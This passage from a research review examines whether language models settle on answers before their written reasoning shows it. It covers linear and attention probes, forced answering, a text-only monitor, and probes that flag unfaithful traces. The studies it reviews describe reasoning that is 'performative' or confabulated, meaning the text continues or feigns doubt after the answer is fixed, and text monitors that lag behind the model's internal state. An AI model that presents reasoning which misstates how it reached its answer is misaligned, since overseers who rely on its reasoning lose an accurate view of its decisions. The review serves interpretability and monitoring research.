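| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

The AUROC is above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 cases. The exceptions are all five models on Logical Deduction and the smallest Qwen on Sports Understanding. Each score comes from the best layer for that model and task, which slightly overstates how well the probes work. With 500 held-out questions split about evenly, an uninformative probe would usually score between 0.45 and 0.55, so picking the highest-scoring of a few dozen layers might give 0.55 or 0.6 by chance. Even the lowest score in the table is too high to be explained this way.

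Cox and colleagues say the results on Logical Deduction are weak because reasoning is useful there. If the model works out its answer while it writes, there is less to find beforehand. Their accuracy figures only partly support this. Averaged over the five models, reasoning adds about 10 percentage points on Logical Deduction, where the average AUROC is 0.75, and about 9 on Sports Understanding, where it is 0.91. Within Logical Deduction, the model that gains most from reasoning, Gemma 2 9B (from 65% to 90%), also has the most readable early answer. Gemma 2 2B gains nothing, and its early answer is the least readable. Its answers may be harder to predict, since it gets only 62% of these questions right and samples its tokens with some randomness.

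They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and made the model answer, using 50 questions per model and task it had originally got right. In 18 of the 20 model-task pairs, at most 20% of the answers changed, which they take as evidence that the models usually didn't need their reasoning. But the share of answers that changed was not consistently lower where the probe scored higher. On Logical Deduction, the three models with the lowest AUROCs changed 0%, 0% and 2% of their answers. On Sports Understanding, Gemma 2 9B changed 52%, even though the probe predicts its answers with an AUROC of 0.956.

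The unreadable answer in Logical Deduction doesn't show that the model needs its reasoning. At the colon, the model only has to produce the next word, so it can leave the answer until something forces it to answer. The 52% may partly reflect damage to the format, as in Mendi and Bent's experiment with filler text.

All five models predate the practice of training models to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the AUROC stayed above 0.9 on Anachronisms but was considerably lower than for the other models on the remaining tasks. They suggest that reasoning models do more of their deciding in the chain of thought. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one model.

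### Arithmetic in several steps

Yes-or-no questions make it hard to control how much work an answer requires. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) instead uses small systems of equations. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples teach the model to copy the equations, write B = 5, substitute it and finish with A = 6. The five levels of problem differ in how many operations the answer takes, whether a variable appears before the equation that defines it, and whether the problem includes an unneeded equation.

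Every value is a single digit. For each variable, token position and layer, a separate linear probe was trained to predict the digit, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 makes 5. A value counted as determined at the first position where the probe at some layer was more than 90% accurate. The table gives the best accuracy before and during the reasoning for Qwen2.5-7B, omitting the value the model doesn't need.

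| Operations needed | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (B = 2) | 100% | 100% |
| One (B = 2 + 3) | 36–51% | 100% |
| Two (A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3) | 17–23% | 95–100% |
| Three | 18% | 100% |

Before the reasoning starts, only values that the question states outright pass the threshold. Values that take one operation are partly readable, and those that take two or three are hardly readable. On the two-step problems, probe accuracy was exactly 17.8% for five of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested. That is the score that would be expected if the probes always predicted the most common digit, so it probably doesn't reflect a faint trace of the answer. During the reasoning, each value becomes readable a few tokens before the model writes it.

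The one-step values suggest that the model does some arithmetic while it reads the question. Across the nine models, the probe's accuracy for B in the typical problem ranged from 29% to 67% before any reasoning was written, and was highest for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. This early arithmetic doesn't seem to be preparation for the answer, because in the problems with an unneeded equation, the probe read the useless value of C about as well (44%) as the useful value of B (48%).

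Kudo and colleagues then tested whether the early values affect the output. They ran the model on two problems with different numbers and copied activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. If the output switches to the other problem's answer, the copied activations influenced it. With Qwen2.5-7B, copying activations from the written steps could switch the final answer, while copying them from the question had little effect. Patching the part of the question where B was partly readable had almost no effect on the value the model wrote for B. In other model families, it had a weak effect. A value can therefore be partly readable from the activations but have little influence on what the model writes.

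They conclude that these traces faithfully reflect the computation. Their evidence is stronger than a probe alone could provide because it includes interventions. But the traces were unusual, since the worked examples dictated every step and the models solved nearly all the problems.

In another of their experiments, the worked examples gave the answer immediately, with no intermediate steps, and Qwen2.5-7B still solved 78% of the two-step problems. Before the output began, the probe could read the answer with 41% accuracy, compared with 18% when the format called for written steps. So the model can do much of this arithmetic without writing out the steps, and it seems to do more of it early when it can't write them out. Most of the computation still happens at the last moment, since the probe's accuracy rises to 81% once the output has begun.

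### Which answers are readable early

Kudo and colleagues don't think their results contradict the earlier ones. A model can answer most of the yes-or-no questions from facts or common sense, and the probes did poorly on Logical Deduction, the task most like arithmetic. This would also explain why the probe results differ between Sports Understanding and Logical Deduction even though reasoning helps about equally on both. The model can judge whether a footballer could go in studs up by recalling what sport he plays, but it has to combine two relations to work out the position of the third book.

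A broader comparison by Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, supports this. They probed Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 12 tasks, from common-sense questions to competition mathematics, having trained the smaller model on those tasks. Their probes read the activations from the first tokens of the trace onwards, so strictly speaking the reasoning had just begun.

On three of the tasks, the early predictions were close to random:

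- Parity asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence.
- Cycle gives a list of links between points and asks whether a path connects two of them.
- Subsum asks for the last digit of the largest sum that a subsequence of a list can have.

Parity and Cycle have only two possible answers, so a yes-or-no format isn't enough to make an answer readable early. In both tasks, each step needs the result of the one before it. Without reasoning, the models answered both at close to chance, which fits the theoretical argument that a single pass through a fixed number of layers can't carry out a long chain of such steps. On Parity, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%.

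The failure is also unlikely to be due to an overly simple probe. Xu and colleagues used a small nonlinear network to make predictions from the activations, so their probe could have found information that no single direction captures. On simpler tasks it did find an early signal, which they describe as a coarse "gist" of the answer that comes from pattern matching, without a plan of the steps.

Early experiments on small models had already found little sign of the answer before the reasoning reached it. They tested five Qwen1.5 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on three-option arithmetic questions such as adding 10 to 50, multiplying by 100 and dividing by 50. Linear probes at a middle layer predicted the trace's final option barely better than chance until the trace had calculated the value, by which point the text more or less stated the answer. The models probably had little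 early answer for the probes to find, since without reasoning they got only 34% to 49% of the questions right, and guessing would give 33%.

In the same experiments, the probes did even worse on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions where reasoning barely helps. If recall makes answers readable early, they should have done well. The labels may explain this result, because these probes had to predict a letter, while the probe for yes-or-no questions only had to separate two meanings. "Option B" stands for something different in every question, so the activations for it may have no common direction. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* provides some support for this explanation. In three model families, it found a direction for whether a choice is correct, which appears at the separator after each choice, among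 other places. A probe trained to predict the letter from a later position could miss that direction.

Letters caused another problem. In one variant, the probes learned to predict the answers the model gave under forced answering. The smaller models preferred certain letters, and the preference depended on which sentence the trace had reached. The probes' predictions seemed to split into two groups early in the trace and then merge, as though the model were changing its mind, but most of this pattern disappeared once the training data no longer contained the letter bias.

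### The car-wash question

All of these studies trained their probes on examples of the model's answers. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, tried to read an early answer without training on such examples, using a question that models tend to get wrong. The question comes from a user who wants to wash their car, says the car wash is 100 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

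Jo asked Qwen3-8B the question 210 times, with five system prompts and with the model's reasoning mode on or off. It recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. In the sampled runs, it answered wrongly 85% to 100% of the time for every combination of prompt and mode, even when the prompt mentioned that the car was in the driveway. Reasoning barely reduced the error rate. It had seemed to help more in a first run, where wrong answers fell as low as 45% for one prompt, but only because a 1,024-token limit had cut off many traces before they reached an answer. The effect vanished when Jo raised the limit to 4,096.

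This shows that the error is robust, but not that the model makes it before it reasons. A model that reasons carefully about distance and weather but overlooks the car would give the same wrong answer. Jo tried to score whether the answer came before the reasoning, but dropped the measure because it didn't agree well enough with human labels.

The evidence for an early answer has to come from the activations. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about activations inserted into it. The oracle had no training on this task. At a point just before the recommendation, Jo asked it whether the model would say walk or drive. It answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 traces that went on to recommend walking. It answered "walk" for only 4 of 23 activations from unrelated prompts, so it has no general bias towards that word. In several cases it answered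 "walk" even though the inserted activations came from a phrase that mentioned driving, so it was not simply repeating words from the text.

But the oracle also answered "walk" for five of the six traces that ended in driving. Jo interprets this to mean that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. That is possible, but a simpler reading is that the oracle detects an association between short distances and walking, which the question creates in every run. The data don't show which explanation is right, because there is only one question and the oracle's answers don't distinguish runs that end in walking from those that end in driving. Comparing them with unrelated prompts about philosophy or recipes doesn't help either. A better comparison would be a prompt that mentions a car and a short distance but asks for something else.

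Jo calls the activation results preliminary. "Walk" readings rose from 6 of 16 at the start of the response to 10 of 16 just before the recommendation, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and Jo tested only one layer. The oracle was very sensitive to wording. When Jo checked it on activations that included the recommendation itself, it got 11 of 16 right if the question offered walk or drive as options, but only 2 of 16 if the question was "What answer is this model going to give?" A failed reading from such an oracle is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent, unless the same wording has passed a similar check.

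### A forecast or a decision

The same doubt applies to the much stronger results on yes-or-no questions. A probe that predicts the answer from activations at the end of the question could get a high AUROC by detecting either a decision the model has already made or features of the question that make one answer likely.

The accuracy figures rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, in which the probe just detects the correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B gets only 67% of the Anachronisms questions right when it reasons. A probe that detected the correct answer perfectly, and nothing else, would predict the model's answers with an AUROC between about 0.67 and 0.80, assuming that half of the correct answers are yes. The actual probe reaches 0.988, so it must also predict most of the model's mistakes, which means it detects something about how this particular model responds to the question.

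The probe used by Cox and colleagues may not be detecting a decision. They think it detects general concepts such as implausibility, which determine the answer once the question is known, and they don't claim it finds a feature meaning "my answer is A". When they translated the probe's direction into the words it makes more likely, the words for the Anachronisms task included "impossible". But a model might represent an iPhone at Iwo Jima as impossible just from reading the sentence, whether or not it had begun to answer. Cox and colleagues call such a concept a pre-committed answer if an observer could infer the answer from it, so their definition doesn't distinguish a decision from a concept that reliably predicts the answer.

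If a model always picks the most likely token, the prompt determines the whole trace and the answer, so in a sense the answer is always present. A powerful enough classifier could then predict any answer from the activations at the colon by solving the problem as the model will. A successful probe is interesting only because it is too simple to do this, and its success still doesn't show whether the model has already worked out the answer or only has the main piece of information it needs. A classifier that sees only the text of the question would at least show how much of the prediction requires activations.

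We can only tell a decision from a forecast by changing something after the probe's reading and checking whether the answer holds. Cox and colleagues altered the activations along the probe's direction, which often changed the answer. They also had GPT-5 edit the models' traces to imply the opposite answer without stating it. The probes are almost perfect on both Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, but after these edits the models switched to the opposite answer in 52% to 78% of cases on Anachronisms and only 10% to 38% on Social Chemistry.

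Misleading reasoning can therefore easily overturn the early answer on Anachronisms, so that answer isn't a commitment in the sense of a fixed answer. The models might still have kept to it in every trace they wrote themselves, since they would rarely write such reasoning unprompted. Two tasks with almost identical probe AUROCs can differ greatly in how easily the model's answer can be changed, because AUROC doesn't measure this.

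## When during the reasoning does the answer become readable?

Researchers have also taken readings at many points along the trace, because a reading taken before the reasoning starts can't show whether the answer stays the same as the model writes. On easy recall questions, large models' answers are usually readable from the first steps, well before the text settles on one. On problems that need a chain of dependent steps, the answer becomes readable only once the model has finished the last step. Forced answering finds the early answers in large models about as well as a probe does, so researchers can usually learn when an answer forms without access to the activations.

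An answer can be available before the model has settled on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can give the correct answer at some point in its trace from whether its answer stays correct at every later point. It tests both by making the model answer partway through 231 arithmetic traces, excluding cases where the model keeps calculating instead of answering. Suppose a model gives B, C, B and B when made to answer at four successive points. B was available at the first point, but the model settled on it only at the third.

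### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the beginning of its trace. They studied two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The four-option questions came from a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where most questions test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, where most need several steps of expert reasoning.

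One method is an attention probe, which reads all the tokens so far instead of just one. It learns to give each token a weight and predicts the answer from the weighted average of their activations. If hᵢ is the activation at token i and the weights αᵢ add up to 1, the average is

z = Σ αᵢ hᵢ.

Boppana and colleagues trained these probes on MMLU traces cut off at random points, so they would work at any stage of the reasoning. In the second method, forced answering, they closed the model's reasoning, began its answer for it, and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. The third method uses a text judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they call a monitor. They gave it the question and the unfinished trace, and told it to name the option the model was heading for or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

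On held-out MMLU questions, the best attention probe for R1 predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy. The best linear probe on single tokens reached 31.85%, barely above chance (about 28%). Both figures are averages over all positions in the trace, including late ones where the text has more or less stated the answer, so 87.98% is not the accuracy at the start.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that R1 represents its answer at only some tokens, which the attention probe can find. This is compatible with the near-perfect accuracy of linear probes on yes-or-no questions, because those probes are always applied at the same token, the colon just before the reasoning.

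A probe that pools the whole text could also be computing part of the answer itself. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This control seems too weak because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions. Even a probe powerful enough to solve the questions would score at chance on held-out ones if trained on them.

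### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were both accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor was much less accurate at first and caught up as the model wrote. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not.

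Their measure of performativity compares how fast two accuracies rise:

performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

They smooth each accuracy curve, take its slope at every 5% of the trace, and average the differences between the two slopes. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 over a trace while the monitor's rises from 0.20 to 0.90. The average slopes are 0.15 and 0.70, so performativity is 0.55. If both rise by the same amount, performativity is 0. They also calculate it with forced answering in place of the probe.

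| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose score on the hard questions is still about half its score on the easy ones. The measure also misses a constant gap between the probe and the monitor, because it compares their slopes. If the probe were 30 points ahead throughout, the slopes would match and performativity would be 0, even though the text lagged behind.

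The probes were not trained on GPQA traces, so their low early accuracy there might only reflect poor transfer. This is a real concern for GPT-OSS, whose best probe averaged 50.7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 67.8% for R1's. The probe result is still believable because forced answering, a behavioural test that needs no training, also started with low accuracy on the hard questions.

The monitor's slow start also needs careful interpretation, because it was instructed not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. It therefore measures how soon the text discloses an answer. A language model free to solve an easy MMLU question could probably have predicted R1's answer before reading any of the trace.

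Boppana and colleagues also repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Early accuracy was highest for the full R1, and the smallest model's probe started near chance. They suggest that small models need to reason through questions that a large one can answer from memory. However, many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to find the answer at all, possibly because of unstable training, so the comparison between sizes is less reliable than the one between easy and hard questions.

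### What a probe adds to forced answering

Forced answering, a behavioural test, also detects the early answers, so the gap between the probe and the monitor does not show that internals succeed where behavioural tests fail. In R1's MMLU traces, the gap with the monitor is larger for forced answering (0.505) than for the probe (0.417).

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether the probe or forced answering was right when the two disagreed. Forced answering was right more often early in R1's MMLU traces, but the difference shrank as the trace went on. On GPQA-Diamond, forced answering was right slightly more often for R1, and also more often for GPT-OSS, where the probe may have transferred poorly. The probe was right more often for GPT-OSS on MMLU.

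The probe's clearest advantage is in the smaller models. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the trace, when the answer should have been getting easier to predict. Boppana and colleagues suspect that cutting off the reasoning puts these models in an unfamiliar situation, so they produce something plausible from the unfinished calculation. A probe avoids this problem because it doesn't interrupt the model. It also takes less compute to run at every token, because the model has already computed the activations.

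These are good reasons to use a probe, but they don't show that internals are needed to learn the timing. For the large models, someone without access to activations could have drawn nearly the same curves by cutting the traces short and asking the models for their answers at that point. The monitor fails on easy questions because it only reads the text, whereas behavioural tests that intervene on the trace do not fail on those questions.

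Forced answering has its own weakness, because the model may work out the answer only when made to give one. If R1 names the right option after one sentence of reasoning, it may have already reached that answer or may have retrieved it only when prompted. A probe avoids this extra computation after the cut, but it may only be predicting the answer from the question, as on the yes-or-no tasks. Neither method can establish that the model had already selected its answer.

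One of R1's MMLU traces shows how an early answer can change. The question asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe predicted option B from the start, which would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 compared the two versions and corrected itself. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time, so stopping at 90% confidence would have meant recording the wrong final answer for R1.

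### Backtracking and stopping early

If a model writes "wait, let me reconsider" when it has been sure of its answer all along, the trace misrepresents its uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then identified the 215 of 522 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

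The confident traces had 0.020 such moments per step and the others had 0.045. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, 0.053 against 0.096. The paper concludes that these moments usually reflect real uncertainty, and its abstract states that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. That phrase is too strong for these figures, since confident traces still contain apparent second thoughts at about half the rate of the others. Hard questions could also cause both the wavering in the text and the lower confidence, even if the wavering doesn't track the confidence.

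A stronger test is whether reconsiderations occur when the probe's prediction shifts. In R1's MMLU traces, they were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift. This relationship disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the reconsiderations sometimes seemed to come before the shift. The results also changed a lot with the size of the window, and Boppana and colleagues found no consistent local link.

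The probe's confidence was well calibrated for R1, so the researchers used it to decide when to stop the reasoning. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of R1's accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% and also kept 97%. The abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, without stating the thresholds. Either way, the saving on MMLU is large partly because those questions need little reasoning. A comparison with R1 answering immediately would show how much of the saving depends on the probe.

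### Comparing the text with the activations step by step

In a broader study, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often the text and the activations reach the answer together. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. At the end of each reasoning step, they applied the logit lens, which converts the activation at a given layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted the model as committed when the token for the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the trace.

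The two labels agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, compared with the 50% expected from two unrelated labels that were each "yes" half the time. Agreement depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. It ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a task about finding paths through a network of invented categories, to 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model on a harder version of MMLU.

Li, Yang and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five overlapping types. They call the most common type, which covers 58.0% of events, "confabulated steps". In these, the text continues after the proxy for commitment has stopped changing, which they interpret as reasoning that continues after the model has settled on an answer.

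The definitions don't quite support that reading. A step counts as confabulated if the labels disagree and the proxy changes by less than 0.02. A step where the text has already named the answer and the proxy stays near zero would also count. In Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses output probabilities, every mismatch was classed as confabulated. The confabulated share is still 56.5% without that model, so Gemma doesn't drive the total, but its result shows that the definition can include steps that may not be confabulated.

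About 85% of the confabulated steps also come from traces where the proxy did not reach the answer two or more steps before the text. Li, Yang and colleagues take this to mean that confabulation is more than a by-product of early commitment. The 58% therefore can't be the share of mismatches that follow an early commitment. In a smaller sample of 1,704 confabulated steps, the proxy stayed above the threshold throughout and averaged 0.85, so the interpretation fits at least some of them.

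The proxy tracks the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model commits to a wrong one, though a measure based on the model's own preferred answer could. It may also reflect the word the model is about to write instead of the answer it has reached. In one algebra trace, Qwen2.5-14B derived that an expression was at least 16 while the proxy was still 0.00. The proxy rose to 1.00 only in the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum value was therefore 16. On the harder version of MMLU, the answer also tended to appear in the text first, perhaps because traces on multiple-choice questions mention the correct option while the model is still going through the list.

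Li, Yang and colleagues also applied a second readout, Patchscopes, which detected the answer at about a quarter of the steps where the logit lens had not. They therefore regard the logit lens as conservative. But if two readouts of the same activations differ that often, the choice of readout could account for some of the 38% mismatch between activations and text.

ProsQA is the most puzzling case. The models got almost none of its questions right without reasoning and over 94% right with it, yet the proxy often indicated commitment near the beginning. In one trace from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, the proxy passed 0.8 at the first step, and the model then wrote more than 30 further steps. These early readings seem to come from the choice of answer token, though they could also reflect a hidden computation that appears in the trace only later. When Li, Yang and colleagues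 removed the answer token's direction from the activations on one question, the model wrote "wumpu" for "wumpus" and "impu" for "impus". The token therefore seems to have been an ending that many of the invented words share, and its probability would rise whenever the model was about to write any of them.

This matters for one of the paper's broader conclusions, that reasoning helps most where text and activations are least aligned. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between alignment and the benefit of reasoning was −0.42, but without ProsQA it was +0.09.

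They also tested whether the confabulated steps mattered, by cutting traces at those steps and making the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step. That comparison favours their interpretation, because they cut where the proxy was highest, and a random cut can fall before the model has worked anything out. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points. This smaller advantage came from tasks with simple answers, such as logical puzzles about the order of objects (8.0 points), and was indistinguishable from zero on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond.

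In a related test, they kept the full trace but replaced the text of a confabulated step with text from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced other steps. On PrOntoQA, a set of formal logic problems, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. So some of the text after the answer forms is unnecessary, but how much depends on the task, and this evidence is behavioural.

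### A sharp boundary

Forced answering can also locate commitment without any proxy. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces from three reasoning models after every sentence and recorded how confident the model was in its answer at each cut. They kept only traces where the model would have been wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. If p(i) is the confidence after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise,

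i* = the i that maximises p(i) − p(i−1).

In 3,119 traces from GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. This difference in size is the evidence that commitment is sudden. The definition alone doesn't show it, because every trace has a largest rise. The selection explains part of the difference, since confidence had to climb by at least 0.5 somewhere in each trace, but it could have climbed in many small steps and mostly didn't.

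The boundary usually came well before the end of the reasoning. Google's Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family affected the position more than the benchmark did, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. Scalena and colleagues had dropped every problem the model could solve without reasoning, which removed most of the easy problems and may partly explain the difference.

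Before the boundary, models often favoured other answers with some confidence and then abandoned them. GPT-OSS traces that contained such a guess were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. A single forced answer before the boundary can therefore look like a commitment even if the model later revises it.

After the boundary, models kept writing "wait" and "but" at the start of sentences about as often as before it, so these words often don't mean that the model is still deliberating. The finding that R1 backtracks less when it is confident does not necessarily contradict this, because the two studies made different comparisons. Boppana and colleagues compared confident traces with other traces and counted the changes of course that the monitor classified as real. Scalena and colleagues compared each trace before and after the boundary and counted these words.

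To check that the later text matters less, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS's traces on AIME 2025, a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary, with the later text removed | After the boundary, with the earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% kept their answer | 95% kept their answer |
| 50% | 27% kept their answer | 72% kept their answer |

The earlier text matters more. But when half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, so the answer still depends partly on what the model writes after the boundary. The comparison is also uneven, because removing the later text prevents the model from repairing the damage. Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning it has no effect on the answer, but caution that it may serve purposes their method doesn't measure.

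They then trained probes to recognise the boundary from activations, using the results of forced answering as labels. On new mathematics problems, the probes fired too early in 2% to 16% of traces, depending on the model, and otherwise fired late, by a median of 9% to 30% of the trace. Probes trained this way can reduce the computation the test needs, but they reproduce its errors and can't show that activations contain information about timing that forced answering misses.

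The probes were still useful for stopping early. GPT-OSS kept 89% of its accuracy and used 39% fewer tokens when it stopped the first time the probe fired, and kept 98% with 26% fewer tokens when it stopped after five firings in a row. This worked better than cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length. Scalena and colleagues did not compare the probes with a rule that makes the model answer every few sentences and stops when the answers agree.

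### Why some answers appear only at the end

Xu and colleagues describe models as short-sighted. On tasks such as Parity, which asks whether a count is odd or even, they could recover the precise answer with a probe only in the last one or two steps before the reasoning was complete.

This seems to contradict a boundary a fifth of the way through the trace, but the studies differ in their tasks, methods and definitions of "early".

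| Study | Tasks | Method | When the answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | Recall questions | Probe on all tokens so far; forced answering | Usually from the start |
| Boppana and colleagues | Expert science questions | The same | Gradually |
| Scalena and colleagues | Problems the model fails without reasoning | Forced answering after each sentence | 13% to 68% of the way through (Gemma and GPT-OSS) |
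| Xu and colleagues | Parity | Probe on one token | After the last digit is counted |

The task explains most of the difference. It is impossible to tell whether a count is odd or even before the last digit, and no shortcut gives a partial answer. Recall questions don't depend on a last step in this way. The studies roughly agree where their tasks overlap. Xu and colleagues also found an early rise in accuracy on MMLU and on common-sense questions.

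The two studies also measure how early the answer appears in different ways. If a trace has ten sentences, and the fifth completes the calculation while the last five check it, Scalena and colleagues would place the boundary at 50%, because they divide by the length of the whole trace. Xu and colleagues, who looked at Parity digit by digit, would report that the answer appeared only when the last necessary step was done. Both would be right, but the two measurements differ little when a trace ends soon after the calculation. The model that Xu and colleagues trained for these tasks wrote traces of about 1,000 characters, compared with more than 10,000 for the Qwen3 models.

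The choice of probe could matter too. Xu and colleagues read one token at a time, so their probe could miss an answer stored at an earlier token. Single-token linear probes failed almost completely on R1, though Xu and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, which may have helped. A missed answer is unlikely to explain the Parity result, because the models also do no better than chance when they have to answer without reasoning. If the answer were stored somewhere they could use it, they should have been able to give it.

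The question is still open for the easier tasks. Xu and colleagues report that their probe's early predictions were less accurate than the model's own answers without reasoning on almost every task, and they infer that the activations hold only a vague gist of the answer early on. They would also get this result if their probe had missed an answer that was in the activations, or if the model worked out the answer only when asked. Training an attention probe on the same Qwen3-32B traces would help to separate these explanations. If it predicted the answer as well as the model could give it, the single-token probe had missed information about the answer.

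## Can a probe sort faithful from unfaithful traces where metrics cannot?

Some researchers have trained probes on traces labelled faithful or unfaithful and compared them with behavioural tests on the same traces. On traces with wrong answers, where the behavioural metrics score at chance, one of these probes reaches an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B but is not significantly better than chance for Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers report larger gains for other detectors, but some of the baselines are weak, and the detectors may be picking up wrong answers or features of the text rather than unfaithfulness.

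### Probes on human-labelled traces

Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on the FaithCoT-Bench traces they had used to audit the behavioural tests. Probing requires a model's weights, so they could use only the traces from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The benchmark stores the text of each trace but not the activations, so they fed each question and finished trace back through a compressed copy of the model that had generated it. They saved the activation at every layer for the last token, which marks the end of the model's turn. Attention at that position can draw on the whole trace.

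Each group had at most 200 traces, so to make it harder for the probe to fit noise, they reduced each activation to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. They trained it on four-fifths of the traces and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every trace had been tested. They treated correct and incorrect answers separately, as in their audit.

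| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Incorrect answers** | 144 traces | 126 traces |
| AUROC at the best layer | 0.709 | 0.616 |
| p-value | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.32 |
| AUROC, layer chosen on training data only | 0.67 ± 0.08 | 0.55 ± 0.08 |
| **Correct answers** | 163 traces, 26 unfaithful | 200 traces, 48 unfaithful |
| AUROC at the best layer | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| p-value | 0.19 | 0.014 |

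The p-values come from shuffling the labels and allow for the choice of the best layer.

On incorrect answers, the probe sorts Llama's traces moderately well. The figure of 0.67 is more trustworthy than 0.709 because the test traces for that figure were not used to choose the layer. When Angdembay and colleagues trained the probe on three of the benchmark's subjects and tested it on the fourth, it reached AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.71. A small nonlinear network did no better. They describe the signal for Qwen as "not detected".

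The two models' results reverse on correct answers. Qwen's probe is statistically significant and Llama's is not, although Llama's has a higher AUROC. The Llama result is based on only 26 unfaithful traces, so it is too uncertain to count as negative. The significance test also used a more conservative version of the probe, which scored 0.679 instead of 0.759.

Probes trained on incorrect answers did not work on correct ones, and vice versa. Averaged over layers, their AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.57, and none was significant. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that unfaithful errors and post-hoc reasoning towards right answers may be different phenomena, which the models represent along different directions, but they acknowledge that small samples and noisy labels could also explain the failure. Either way, an auditor would need a separate probe for each group, and would have to know whether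 an answer was right before choosing one.

All of these activations come from the end of a finished trace, so the results give no evidence about when the model formed its answer. A probe could separate the two kinds of trace at that point even if the model chose each answer only in the last sentence of the trace.

### Is the probe better than the behavioural tests?

The claim that a probe succeeds where metrics fail depends on one group of traces from one model. On incorrect answers, Llama's probe scored 0.67, while none of the metrics scored above 0.55. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the metrics' scores cover Llama and Qwen together. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.67 on 144 traces has a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.76, which slightly overlaps the interval for step removal. Qwen's probe, at 0.55, is no better than the metrics.

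Unlike the metrics, the probe also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. To check whether this explained its success, Angdembay and colleagues trained a classifier on the same kind of labels, using numerical summaries of the text from RoBERTa, a small language model. The classifier scored 0.446 and 0.474 on incorrect answers, no better than chance. Training on labels was therefore not enough to match the probe, although the researchers caution that a stronger text model might narrow the gap.

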